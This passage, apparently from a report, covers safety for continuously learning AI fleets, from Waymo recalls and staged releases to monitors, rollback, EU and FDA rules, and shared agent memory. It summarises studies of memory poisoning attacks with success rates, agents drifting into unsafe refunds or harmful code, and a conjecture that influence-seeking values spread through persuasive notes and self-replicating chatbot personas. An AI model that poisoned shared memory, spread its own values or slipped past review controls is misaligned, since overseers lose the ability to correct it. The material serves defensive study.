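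Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the update. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus. The immediate cause was different this time, but the update was meant to prevent this outcome. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

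A second fault shows how a shared trigger causes failures in clusters. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns 3,871 Waymos that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. One did so in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April, driving past ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Twelve of these 13 cases happened on two days, so a check of the fleet on a typical day would have found no such failures.

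Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software in June, and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce the risk, and that three cars entered a closed freeway three days later. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet.

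Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, and Rivers also cites the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a fault that puts many cars in the same danger on the same night.

### The four stages of a release

In a *staged release*, a developer first gives an update to a small part of the fleet and widens its use only if the results meet criteria set beforehand. Lonkar describes a version for AI agents that change their own prompts, memories or tools. An update becomes a *candidate* when the developer freezes it, and *audit-passed* when it passes the statistical tests and mandatory checks. It then enters a *canary* stage of limited use. If it meets the criteria there, it is *committed* and becomes the current policy. If it fails, the developer restores the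 old version.

The mandatory checks cover, for example, which tools the agent may use, which data it may read and which actions need human approval. A high task score can't make up for failing one of them. Lonkar prefers fixed rules for these checks and advises against relying on a trained classifier alone for any requirement that must never be broken.

Besides limiting the canary stage's share of traffic, the developer can restrict which customers the agent serves, how many tool calls it makes or how much it spends. The right limits depend on what the agent can do. Sending 1% of requests to a new version is reasonable for an agent that summarises documents. If the agent can change a company's records, Lonkar suggests running the new version silently or having a person approve each action. A named person should have the authority to stop the stage, and the developer should set the stopping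 rules before it starts. A developer who checks the results every day also needs either a sequential test or a fixed limit, such as stopping after the second serious error.

Lonkar tested only the audit, using simulated scores. As in the experiment with an overoptimistic AI judge, each trial was a series of ten candidates, about half of them harmful. When the judge was accurate or overrated candidates by only 0.10, an audit that didn't correct for the judge's bias accepted every good candidate and no harmful ones. With the correction and 5,000 cases per sample, the audit accepted only 52.6% of good candidates with the accurate judge and 76.2% with the judge that overrated them by 0.10.

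The correction failed when the developer checked the judge on unrepresentative cases. In this test, the judge overrated harmful candidates by 0.25 during the audit but by only 0.05 in the cases used to check it. The audit accepted at least one harmful candidate in each of the 3,000 series, even with 100,000 cases in each sample, and more data of the same kind would not have helped.

The audit can also be slow. Lonkar calculates that a developer needs up to 84,564 cases per measure to be reasonably sure of accepting a first candidate that clears a requirement by 0.10, and up to 231,929 for a hundredth candidate with the same margin. These are cautious upper figures, and the paired methods used elsewhere can need far fewer. No one has tested the whole process on a working agent, and the simulations do not include the canary stage, so they provide no evidence about how many faults that stage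 would catch.

### What limited use can reveal

Simple arithmetic gives a better idea of what to expect from a canary stage. Suppose an update introduces a fault that occurs once per 1,000 instance-days. If 100 instances run it for one day, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The developer would probably see nothing, release the update to all 10,000 instances, and have about ten failures the next day. The chance depends on the total number of instance-days:

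| Limited use | Fault once per 1,000 instance-days | Once per 10,000 | Once per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 instances for 1 day | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 instances for 30 days | 95.0% | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 instances for 7 days | 99.9% | 50.3% | 6.8% |

Waymo's school-bus fault was hard to find by this standard. The company's 3,067 cars received twelve citations for it in about two months, or roughly one per 15,000 car-days. A hundred cars running the new software for 30 days would have had only about an 18% chance of receiving even one. Some cases drew no citation, so careful monitoring could have had a better chance of catching the fault, but Waymo knows of no case before the broad release.

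The table assumes that instances fail independently. If a trigger affects every instance in a city at once, on one day in 1,000, then a thousand instances there are no more likely to reveal it than one, and the developer would have to wait about 3,000 days to be 95% sure of seeing it. It therefore makes sense to spread the first instances over different places and conditions and to run the stage for longer. But a canary stage held in July still won't include school buses or ice, however many cars take part.

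A moderate increase in the rate of an existing failure is also hard to detect. Suppose the old policy fails once per 1,000 instance-days, the new one fails twice, and the developer watches 3,000 instance-days. The old policy would average three failures and the new one six. If the developer stops the release at seven or more failures, they have a 3% chance of stopping a harmless update and only a 39% chance of catching the harmful one.

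Long release stages are hard to combine with fast learning. Lonkar insists that the candidate stay frozen during limited use, since otherwise the version being observed is no longer the one that passed the audit. In 30 days, a system that retrains every five hours produces 144 new candidates. Its developer could release them untested, test a few and discard the rest, or let training continue in the background and pick one version a month for release. The last option seems the most sensible for anything that can injure people, but it slows learning, particularly for systems like Cursor's, which need fresh data from the latest policy.

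### Monitoring the fleet

A *runtime monitor* watches instances during use and calls for help or stops them when it detects a problem. Liu and colleagues built one for robots that perform many tasks. A neural network predicts, in compressed form, several versions of what the robot's cameras might show over the next few steps, and two detectors examine the predictions.

One detector detects signs of failure. It was trained on the moments just before human operators took over, on the assumption that something was going wrong. The other detects unfamiliar situations. It compares the predicted scene with clusters of the robot's past experience of the task, and raises an alarm if the scene is too far from the nearest cluster. Together, the robots and their human helpers completed more than 95% of tasks on average. That figure includes the human corrections, so it doesn't measure how safe the policy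 would be alone.

The two detectors cover different problems, but both could miss a fault introduced by an update. A stopped school bus is a familiar sight, so a detector of unfamiliar scenes would probably not flag it. A detector trained on past interventions might also miss a mistake that no earlier version had made. Liu and colleagues retrain their detectors after each round and relax the threshold for tasks on which the robot rarely needs help. This saves operators a lot of work, but a new fault in a task that used to go well would be checked against the most relaxed threshold. A developer should at least freeze the monitor while testing a new policy, so that a drop in alarms can't be due to a less sensitive monitor.

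False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If it raises one on 1% of instance-days, a fleet of 10,000 produces 100 false alarms a day, and operators may stop taking alarms seriously. A common fault can instead produce too many genuine requests for help. If a shared trigger makes every instance ask at once, 20 operators would have 500 requests each. Instances therefore need a safe action they can take without an operator, such as stopping or pulling over.

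Combining alarms across the fleet also helps. One car entering a closed lane could be an isolated error, but two on the same night suggest a common fault. A central system could then keep all the other cars off the freeway without waiting for an engineer to find the cause. The system needs each car's policy version to determine whether the problem began with an update.

### Keeping some instances on an older version

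During a canary stage, most of the fleet still runs the old policy, so the developer can compare the two policies under the same weather and traffic. After full release, that comparison is gone, and if failures rise the following month, the developer can't easily tell whether the update or an early winter is responsible. Keeping a random 5% or 10% of instances on the old policy for longer preserves the comparison.

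Keeping some instances on the older version also limits the damage from a new common fault, though not by much when that group is small. With 1,000 of 10,000 instances on the older version, a trigger that affects only the new one still disables 9,000. An even split would protect half the fleet, but that half would miss improvements, including safety fixes. The older group should therefore still receive urgent security patches, and the developer should end the comparison once the new version is clearly safer.

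An older version protects against faults introduced after it, but not against faults it already had. NHTSA's reports on Waymo include an example of each. The school-bus fault first appeared in the August 2025 release, so cars on the previous version would not have had it. The construction-zone recall covers software from March 2022 to May 2026, so a car running a version from a year earlier would have been recalled too. Successive policies share much of their training data, and fine-tuned ones start from the same weights, so they will often fail in the same situations. A separately designed backup would protect better than last month's policy, but it would cost much more.

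### What a rollback can restore

*Rollback*, which means returning instances to an earlier version, is the standard remedy for a bad update. One advantage over a quick correction is that the earlier version already has a record. If conditions haven't changed, its count of failure-free trials can continue from where it stopped, while a corrected version is a new candidate and has to start its own count.

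Rollback works only if the developer has prepared for it. Lonkar recommends practising the whole procedure in advance. Restoring an old prompt or set of weights may not be enough if the agent's memory has changed format or a connected tool has a new interface. If the update changed the shared memory, the developer also needs a snapshot of that memory from before the update. The developer must also remove from the training pool any experience that instances collected under the bad version, or the next update may reintroduce the fault.

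Sometimes there is no safe earlier version to return to. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. Every version since March 2022 had the fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted all 3,791 cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads that might flood. It had no final correction when it filed the report in May. A restriction like this is much easier to check than a retrained policy because its effect doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. Before release, a developer should have one ready for each kind of place or task that the fleet could temporarily do without.

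Rolling back or restricting a policy doesn't undo what instances have already done. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the rollback could not reverse decisions users had already made on its advice. Restoring a coding agent's old version doesn't recall an email, retrieve leaked data or recover a deleted database that had no backup. Some actions can be partly remedied, for example by refunding a mistaken payment, but an injury caused by a robot can't be reversed in a comparable way. Lonkar suggests planning such remedies together with the rollback.

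Lonkar therefore advises developers to identify irreversible actions before a candidate enters limited use and to control them more strictly than other actions. For software, a delay is often enough. If an agent's payments and deletions are held for an hour, a monitor has that time to find the fault, and the developer can cancel any that are still pending. A car or a robot arm acts immediately, so the safety filter has to block a harmful action before it happens, or the developer has to keep the instance out of situations where it could take one.

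## Auditing policies that change between checks

A staged release requires someone to decide when an update goes out. When agents share a memory, often nobody makes that decision. One agent saves a note during a job, another reads it a minute later, and the fleet's behaviour has changed before anyone could test it. Fleets that broadcast new weights every few minutes without testing them have much the same problem.

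### How a lesson spreads without retraining

After a task, an agent with a memory writes a short text, such as "customers calm down if you offer a refund". Software stores the text and indexes it by meaning. When another agent gets a similar request, the software finds the closest entries and adds them to the model's input. The agent then acts according to

π(a | o, r),

where r is the retrieved text. Because r depends on everything the fleet has written so far, any new entry can change the shared policy.

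*SkillClaw* (2026) describes a system that collects sessions from many users' agents and uses them to revise a shared skill library. Its designers pool sessions because one user's sessions rarely provide enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a fix that suits only that user. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026), the system tests proposed changes in users' environments and shares only the ones it accepts. An auditor could add an admission test at that step. *MindMemOS* (2026) keeps every version of each skill and groups recorded sessions by the version they used, so a developer can trace a fault and roll the skill back.

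Sharing can also leak information. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns one researcher's preferred crystallography settings, writes them into a group "playbook", and later reveals that person's unpublished work to a colleague. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) separates reusable experience from personal preferences, which should help, but the crystallography settings are reusable experience that also reveals the project.

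### Unsafe behaviour from ordinary memories

An agent can become less safe through its memory even if nobody attacks it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent work through a standard set of software problems three times and save the strategies it learned. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its input, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

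They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. If a fleet of agents had shared that memory, one customer could have changed how all of them handled refunds.

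In a larger test, the team wrote 40 histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, then gave seven leading models a case where the shortcut would do harm. The models acted unsafely 71.8% of the time on average, and never did so without the histories in memory. Because the researchers designed the histories to mislead, the test measures how readily models follow a bad record and gives little evidence of how often such records arise. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the average to 51.4%.

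Skills can also become unsafe when agents reuse them for a different job. One agent built a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Approving a skill once is therefore not enough if agents can use it anywhere.

When an agent gets worse over time, it is hard to show that memory is the cause. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on a mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations such as leaking private information mounted over time, but they also mounted for an agent with no memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive.

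The team's solution would also suit a fleet audit. They replay the first 200 interactions, freeze a copy of the memory, and ask a fixed set of 40 questions without saving anything from the test. They repeat this after 400 interactions, 600 and so on, and also ask the same questions with no memory. They attribute a violation to the memory only if the answer is unsafe with it and safe without it, and they can trace the unsafe content to a stored entry.

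In two simulated offices, memory systems that searched widely through old material eventually caused violations on about 30–50% of the questions. A system restricted to recent material often stayed at 10–20%. The team had chosen questions that caused problems in a pilot, so these rates are not typical of everyday use. Viol
rates also rose on randomly chosen questions, but were lower. The rise persisted when the order of the interactions was shuffled, so the main cause was the amount of material in memory.

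Summaries caused some of the violations. In one example, a memory combined two employees' severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range, and the agent promised a third employee £20,000. No stored email contained that figure, so checking each email separately would have found nothing wrong.

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, tested nine models with memories that mixed correct and misleading entries. Each case had three rounds, and in some runs a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution. These are the shares of unsafe answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about subjects such as health and finance:

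| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 27.3% | 32.3% | 21.2% |
| Misleading memory | 67.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Misleading memory and biased feedback | 66.0% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| The same, with safety instructions | 42.0% | 49.0% | 66.0% |
| The same, with tools to check and correct entries | 19.0% | 23.0% | 30.0% |

The correction tools clearly helped, but they included web search, so some of the improvement may come from looking up the answer. Memory also did not cause all of the unsafe behavior. On tasks that involved software tools, the model Qwen3-32B acted unsafely in 78.3% of first-round cases without memory and 77.1% with it.

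### Poisoned memories

An attacker may be able to plant a harmful entry in an agent's memory without direct access to it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that work through ordinary conversation, or through a document or web page that the agent reads and summarises. The entry may have no effect until weeks later, in another session, so a monitor that examines one session at a time can't see both the cause and the result.

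The reported success rates depend on which attempts are counted. One attack succeeded at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned. Another succeeded in 76.6% of the attempts in which the agent retrieved the poisoned entry, but in only 35.6% of all attempts, which implies that the agent retrieved it less than half the time. A developer estimating the overall risk needs the lower figure, which could rise if a new search method found the entry more often.

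*AgentCanary* (2026) found that poisoned memories affected most of the models it tested, though Claude Opus 4.6 resisted them much better than the others. The agents rarely examined their own notes as carefully as new material from outside. This is a particular problem in a fleet, because an agent's "own" notes may come from thousands of other instances.

### Controlling what enters a memory and what leaves it

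*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that agents store little by default, and that people be able to review and revoke what the agents store. Lin and colleagues would require every entry to come from an authenticated source with permission to write it, and to carry a record of the earlier entries it was based on. They would also require agents to retrieve only entries that the person they are working for may see.

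These rules would stop some attacks, but not the refund lesson, because an authorised agent wrote it and the customer really had given a high rating. A fleet developer could therefore keep new entries private to the instance that wrote them until they pass a test, much like a candidate policy. Lin and colleagues cite a system that checks entries when they move from private to shared memory. The delay would slow learning only for lessons that the developer wants to spread.

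Software can also check entries just before an agent uses them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that predicts from the request and the retrieved text whether the answer will be unsafe. It caught 97.0% of violations in one simulated office and 98.4% in the other. Judging by its overall scores, around half of its alarms were false. That is tolerable if the agent only has to answer without the memory after an alarm, but not if a person has to review each one.

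Expiry dates limit how long a bad lesson lasts, and the results for recent-only memory suggest that they would help. However, Lin and colleagues warn that if software keeps the entries that agents use most, it may preserve a malicious entry and discard legitimate ones.

Deleting an entry often leaves its effects in place, because agents may have copied it into summaries, lessons and other skills. In one experiment cited in the survey, removing harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

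Thorough deletion can erase a large share of the memories derived from the original data. Another system in the survey records every source available to the model when it wrote a summary, and deletes the summary if any of those sources is deleted. When the model summarised whole conversations, deleting 1% of the original messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories. When it summarised four messages at a time, the same deletion erased only 3.8%. A developer who expects to delete data can limit this loss by having each summary cover only a few messages from the start.

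To verify a deletion, Lin and colleagues propose choosing a set of probing questions and a limit ε, and requiring that

Pr(a probe reveals the deleted content) ≤ ε.

With ε at 1%, the 3/p rule gives about 300 probes, all of which must reveal nothing. The result applies only to the kinds of question in the probe set. The test should also cover shared files, working summaries and cached data, since an agent can pick up the lesson from any of them. If the developer later rolls the memory back, the restored version must leave out anything people have asked to delete in the meantime.

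### Bounded, readable and shared learning

How much these problems matter depends on the kind of learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls learning *unbounded* if the system can move arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. It also distinguishes readable changes, such as notes in plain English, from opaque ones, such as most changes to weights. A third distinction is whether learning stays with one instance or is shared by many. All three distinctions are matters of degree.

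| System | Changes to inspect | Readable | Who receives a bad lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notes file for one user | At most a few pages | Yes | One user |
| Skill library for a fleet | Grows with use | Yes, but perhaps too long to read in full | The fleet |
| Weights trained on fleet data | Potentially every weight | Mostly not | The fleet |

The post's main concern is learning that is unbounded, opaque and shared, because a developer can't easily see what has spread or remove it. With readable notes, a monitor can inspect what the agent retained, and the developer can delete the notes and return to the tested version. A short file is quick to check but may still be harmful, since the refund lesson would fit in one sentence.

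Readable text may also omit information that affects a model's decisions. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model decided differently when it reused its stored internal state than when it read the same visible text from scratch. And files are easy to copy, so an agent whose acquired personality consists entirely of text could spread that personality without stealing any weights.

### Whether influence-seeking values would spread most readily

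The post summarises Alex Mallen's argument that some values would spread through a fleet more readily than others. Most values give an instance no particular reason to care what later instances want, but an instance that values long-term influence has a reason to make later instances share that value, for example by writing persuasive notes. Such values could therefore become common even if they were rare at first. Mallen also argues that most such values are dangerous.

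A small difference in how often instances pass on a value can determine whether it spreads or disappears. Suppose 100 instances hold each of two values. Each round, an instance with the first value passes it on to an average of 0.9 later instances, and an instance with the second passes it on to an average of 1.1. After 50 rounds, the first value has probably disappeared and the second has about 11,700 holders. But if a review of new notes blocks a fifth of the second value's transmissions, its average falls from 1.1 to 0.88 and it dies out too. A control can therefore be useful even if it misses most of the bad notes, as long as instances can't find a way around it.

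The argument depends on some instance acquiring such a value. The post suggests that this could happen through reflection. An agent might notice that being helpful sometimes conflicts with being honest, decide which matters more, and save its conclusion where other instances will read it. The post acknowledges that several other researchers disagree with its view of how likely this is.

There is some evidence that values can spread between AI instances. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a later agent with normal instructions would act on an unwanted goal left in memory. It did so in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt had stated the goal, and in 18% when the prompt had described only the first agent's values. Outside the laboratory, the post cites chatbot personas that persuaded users to post prompts that would recreate them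 elsewhere. These personas valued self-preservation or self-replication. Mallen's argument would predict this, but personas with no interest in spreading would also have been less likely to attract attention.

In the experiment, the researchers supplied the goals, and in the chatbot cases, people did the copying, so neither shows a deployed fleet developing influence-seeking values and spreading them through its own memory. That remains a conjecture. Bad shortcuts such as the refund lesson can spread without any such motive, and this seems the more immediate problem.

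### Mapping where learning could lead

Testing snapshots of a policy, even frequently, reveals only what has already happened. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating the whole trajectory. They distinguish three levels of learning: changes that last for one session, changes to a memory that later sessions can read, and changes to the weights or other parameters. A shared memory belongs to the second level and fleet training to the third, and a system can use both.

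In every case, the system has an internal state z, which includes its memories and weights, and its output for an input x follows the distribution

p(· | z, x).

Unlike in a frozen system, z in a learning system changes with each input, output and piece of feedback. Since z is far too large to examine directly, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose tracking a shorter *behavioural profile* of what the system can do and tends to do.

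Before release, evaluators would let copies of the system learn in sandboxes for many sessions. Some copies would get inputs written by the evaluators, including attacks. Others would interact with simulated users or choose their own tasks. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning and measure the profile. The results should show which kinds of behaviour the system can reach and how likely each is under ordinary use.

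The same runs would provide training data for a *predictive monitor*. It would use the current state and some upcoming inputs to forecast the later profile and the uncertainty of that forecast. A developer could then pause learning before the behaviour became unsafe. The paper cites an existing model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within one session, but does not test the full proposal.

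Pacchiardi and colleagues take two possible obstacles from the theory of dynamical systems. One is *chaos*, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If the difference between two nearly identical policies doubles with every update, a difference of one part in a million becomes as large as the whole quantity after 20 updates, or about four days in a system that updates every five hours. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten updates, or about two days.

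The other obstacle is that a system may have several *attractors*, states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay near. The refund lesson might create one, since each refund earns a high rating that strengthens the lesson. If 300 sandbox runs all end well, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such runs end badly. But if one history in 10,000 leads to a dangerous state, they had a 97% chance of missing it, and an attacker could search for that history.

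Evaluators can demonstrate either problem with very few runs, but proving that neither exists would require knowing about every possible state. Whether real AI systems behave this way is an open question. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest testing today's systems to find out, and designing new ones that are easier to predict. Under a *contractive* update rule, for example, learning brings different states closer together, so small differences fade. Developers could also limit how much a system learns before its next check, or make learning stop automatically when forecasts become unreliable.

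Pacchiardi and colleagues consider several objections to their programme. The first is that it may fail if no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. They accept that only experiments can settle whether one can. A second objection is that existing output filters are enough, but filters can miss new kinds of behaviour or catch them too late. A third is that developers should test the system after each learning step, as researchers do with narrower systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that this is impossible for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user.

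That reply is weaker for a fleet with one shared policy, because there is one current state to test instead of millions. But forecasting is harder for such a fleet, because a realistic sandbox would have to simulate thousands of instances learning from one another. The real fleet also follows only one trajectory, so there are no other copies that could reveal that it has gone wrong.

### Limits on drift and checks on internal mechanisms

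In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested some more immediate safeguards for systems that keep learning, and said that none of them was fully developed. One is a limit on drift,

D(πₖ, π₀) ≤ d,

where π₀ is the last version that evaluators tested fully, πₖ is the version now in use, and D measures how different they are. If the difference exceeds d, the system needs a new evaluation.

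The choice of D is crucial. In the coding experiment by Shao and colleagues, refusals fell by 45 percentage points without any change to the weights, so a limit on weight changes would have allowed the fall. Certified regions avoid this problem for some small networks because they come with a proof about behaviour. For other systems, measuring behaviour on a fixed set of probes makes more sense. With 1,000 harmful requests, a fall in refusals from 99% to 97% would mean about 20 more harmful answers, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The probes can't detect drift in behaviour they don't cover.

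Shao and colleagues let two small models train themselves for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, so regular tests gave some warning. The refund lesson, however, appeared suddenly between two tests. For memories, it would be better to run a test whenever a new entry concerns something sensitive, such as payments or permissions, and to withhold the entry from other instances until the test is finished. The tests should leave no trace in memory or training data, or the system may learn to pass them.

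Another suggestion is to separate fixed parts that preserve safety from parts that learn. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't separate the weights responsible for refusing harmful requests from those that improve performance. But an agent with frozen weights and a changing memory has this separation, and it still refused fewer harmful requests. Freezing a component helps only if the learning part can't override it. A safety filter that checks every action last and can block it meets this condition, at least for harms that someone can define.

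Evaluators could also check whether the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour remain intact after each update. If researchers had identified 50 features responsible for refusals, software could examine them after every batch of training, which would be much faster than trying thousands of prompts. This check might also detect damage before behaviour changed. In the OpenAI experiments on bad advice, for example, a "toxic persona" feature became more active before the misalignment score rose. For memories, Lin and colleagues describe a detector that recognises poisoned answers from differences in the model's internal activity.

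These experiments are encouraging but far from continuous checks on a fleet. Training can change what a feature does, or create a new route to the same behaviour. A check could then show the old refusal mechanism intact even though the model no longer relies on it. The Oxford initiative says that mature methods for following such changes don't yet exist. For now, internal checks are better used to trigger further testing than to approve an update.

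### The case against freezing policies

Developers could avoid all these difficulties by freezing their policies, but a frozen policy can also become unsafe. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a deployed system should keep learning if its environment is too complex to master in advance and it still receives a reliable reward. Robots wear out, users change their habits, developers revise their goals, and situations arise that nobody foresaw. The system's own actions also change its environment. For example, when the ride company Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger, it changes where drivers are available next.

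The researchers demonstrated the problem with a simulated pendulum that a motor had to swing upright while its joint slowly rusted. One policy kept learning for 250,000 steps. They saved a copy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further learning. The copies had learned to apply too little force for the rustier joint and got worse, while the policy that kept learning stayed close to the best possible performance. On a pendulum that didn't rust, copies saved after the policy had learned the task did just as well as the policy that kept learning.

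Lyft's continuously learning matching system let drivers complete millions of additional rides a year and increased annual revenue by over $30 million. Before launching it worldwide, the company ran extensive experiments in which it alternated between matching policies in live use. It therefore tested a learning method as well as a particular policy, as an auditor of a continuously learning system needs to do.

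Behdin and colleagues respond to the objection that fixed policies are safer because people can test them exhaustively. They reply that such policies either degrade unsafely or need human intervention, which has its own risks. The point about degradation is convincing for a robot whose brakes are wearing out, but the point about intervention is less convincing, because the pendulum experiment compares continuous learning with never updating a saved copy. Most developers would instead retrain the policy, test it and release a new version. The argument also requires a reward that developers can trust, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for GPT-4o were plentiful but did not reliably measure whether its answers were good for people.

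In practice, developers usually have to choose how long to keep each version frozen. If wear reduces a robot's braking by 1% a month and the safety margin is 5%, the developer has up to five months to test the next version, assuming nothing else requires an earlier update. If a new kind of roadworks appears overnight, no testing schedule is fast enough, and the developer has to restrict where its cars go. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a possible compromise in which companies let a system learn continuously in-house and release snapshots only as fast as they can evaluate them.

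Behdin and colleagues also recommend keeping a fallback policy ready in case the learning policy misbehaves. This is sensible, but the fallback is itself frozen, so it may fail when the fleet needs it if nobody has tested it since the joint began to rust.

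## What regulators require and what auditors can see

How long a developer keeps a version frozen also depends on the law. If every update needed a new approval that took months, many developers would stop updating, and their systems would get worse as conditions changed. But regulators would often learn about a bad update only after it had done harm if none needed approval. The rules for medical devices, cars and general-purpose AI fall at different points between these extremes.

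### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker can make such a change without applying again if it described the change beforehand in an optional *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA first issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

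Agency staff explained the plan's three parts in a webinar on the guidance, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and how well the device must perform afterwards. The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed beforehand, and release it. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how the changes affect one another and the rest of the device. In effect, the FDA approves part of the update rule U along with the first version of the policy.

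The staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. If a retrained version works 20% faster and is just as accurate, the maker can release it and only has to record the change. If the maker wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it has to apply again, because the plan doesn't include that change.

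### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, a device with such a plan, analyses CT scans of the lungs and reports whether they suggest idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease that can otherwise take a surgical biopsy to diagnose. In November 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared the plan, which lets the device's maker, Imvaria, change the model's architecture, train it on new data, or add inputs other than the scan. The public summary lists worse performance, overall or on new kinds of patient, as the main risk of each change. Imvaria has to test for this with the same statistical standards it used for the original device.

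Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, describe the resulting update. Their co-authors include Imvaria's chief executive. Version 2 adds a second network that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1. The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, and the plan allowed version 2 to be up to 10 percentage points worse on each measure:

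| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both ranges are well above −10, so version 2 passed. The two versions disagreed about ten patients. Based on the published percentages, version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two.

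This admission test is much like Ma and Wu's and shares some of its weaknesses. A 10-point margin would have let sensitivity fall from 41% to 31%. According to the FDA's summary, the plan compares each new version with the prior one, which could let losses build up over several updates, whereas the webinar recommends comparing every version with the unmodified device. Imvaria's fixed minimums, 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity, at least limit how far the device could decline. The study of version 1 also used the same 300 patients. If Imvaria keeps testing new versions on them, its results will gradually become less trustworthy, as happens whenever developers reuse test cases.

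### Automatic and continuous updates

A plan can cover automatic updates, which National Law Review equates with continuous learning. The maker has to state whether each change will be manual or automatic, and whether it will be global or local. An update to a fleet's shared policy is global. FDA staff acknowledged that automatic changes are more complex and suggested setting boundaries on them. For a small network, a certified region could provide such a boundary.

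The staff also recommended that a plan contain only a few specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. A plan to "keep learning from experience" would probably be too vague, but a plan to allow retraining every five hours might be acceptable if software ran the approved test on each candidate policy.

Fibresolve is far from that pace, since Imvaria published the results of this one update almost nine months after the FDA cleared the plan. The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, but many makers may not retrain their devices at all. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found few authorised devices report retraining after release.

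### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act puts its strictest product rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change requires a new assessment if it is a *substantial modification*, meaning that the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

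Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants and retrains it every month. If the documentation describes the retraining and the limits on how performance may change, an update within those limits needs no new assessment. If the company starts selling the tool for choosing which employees to dismiss, the tool needs a new assessment.

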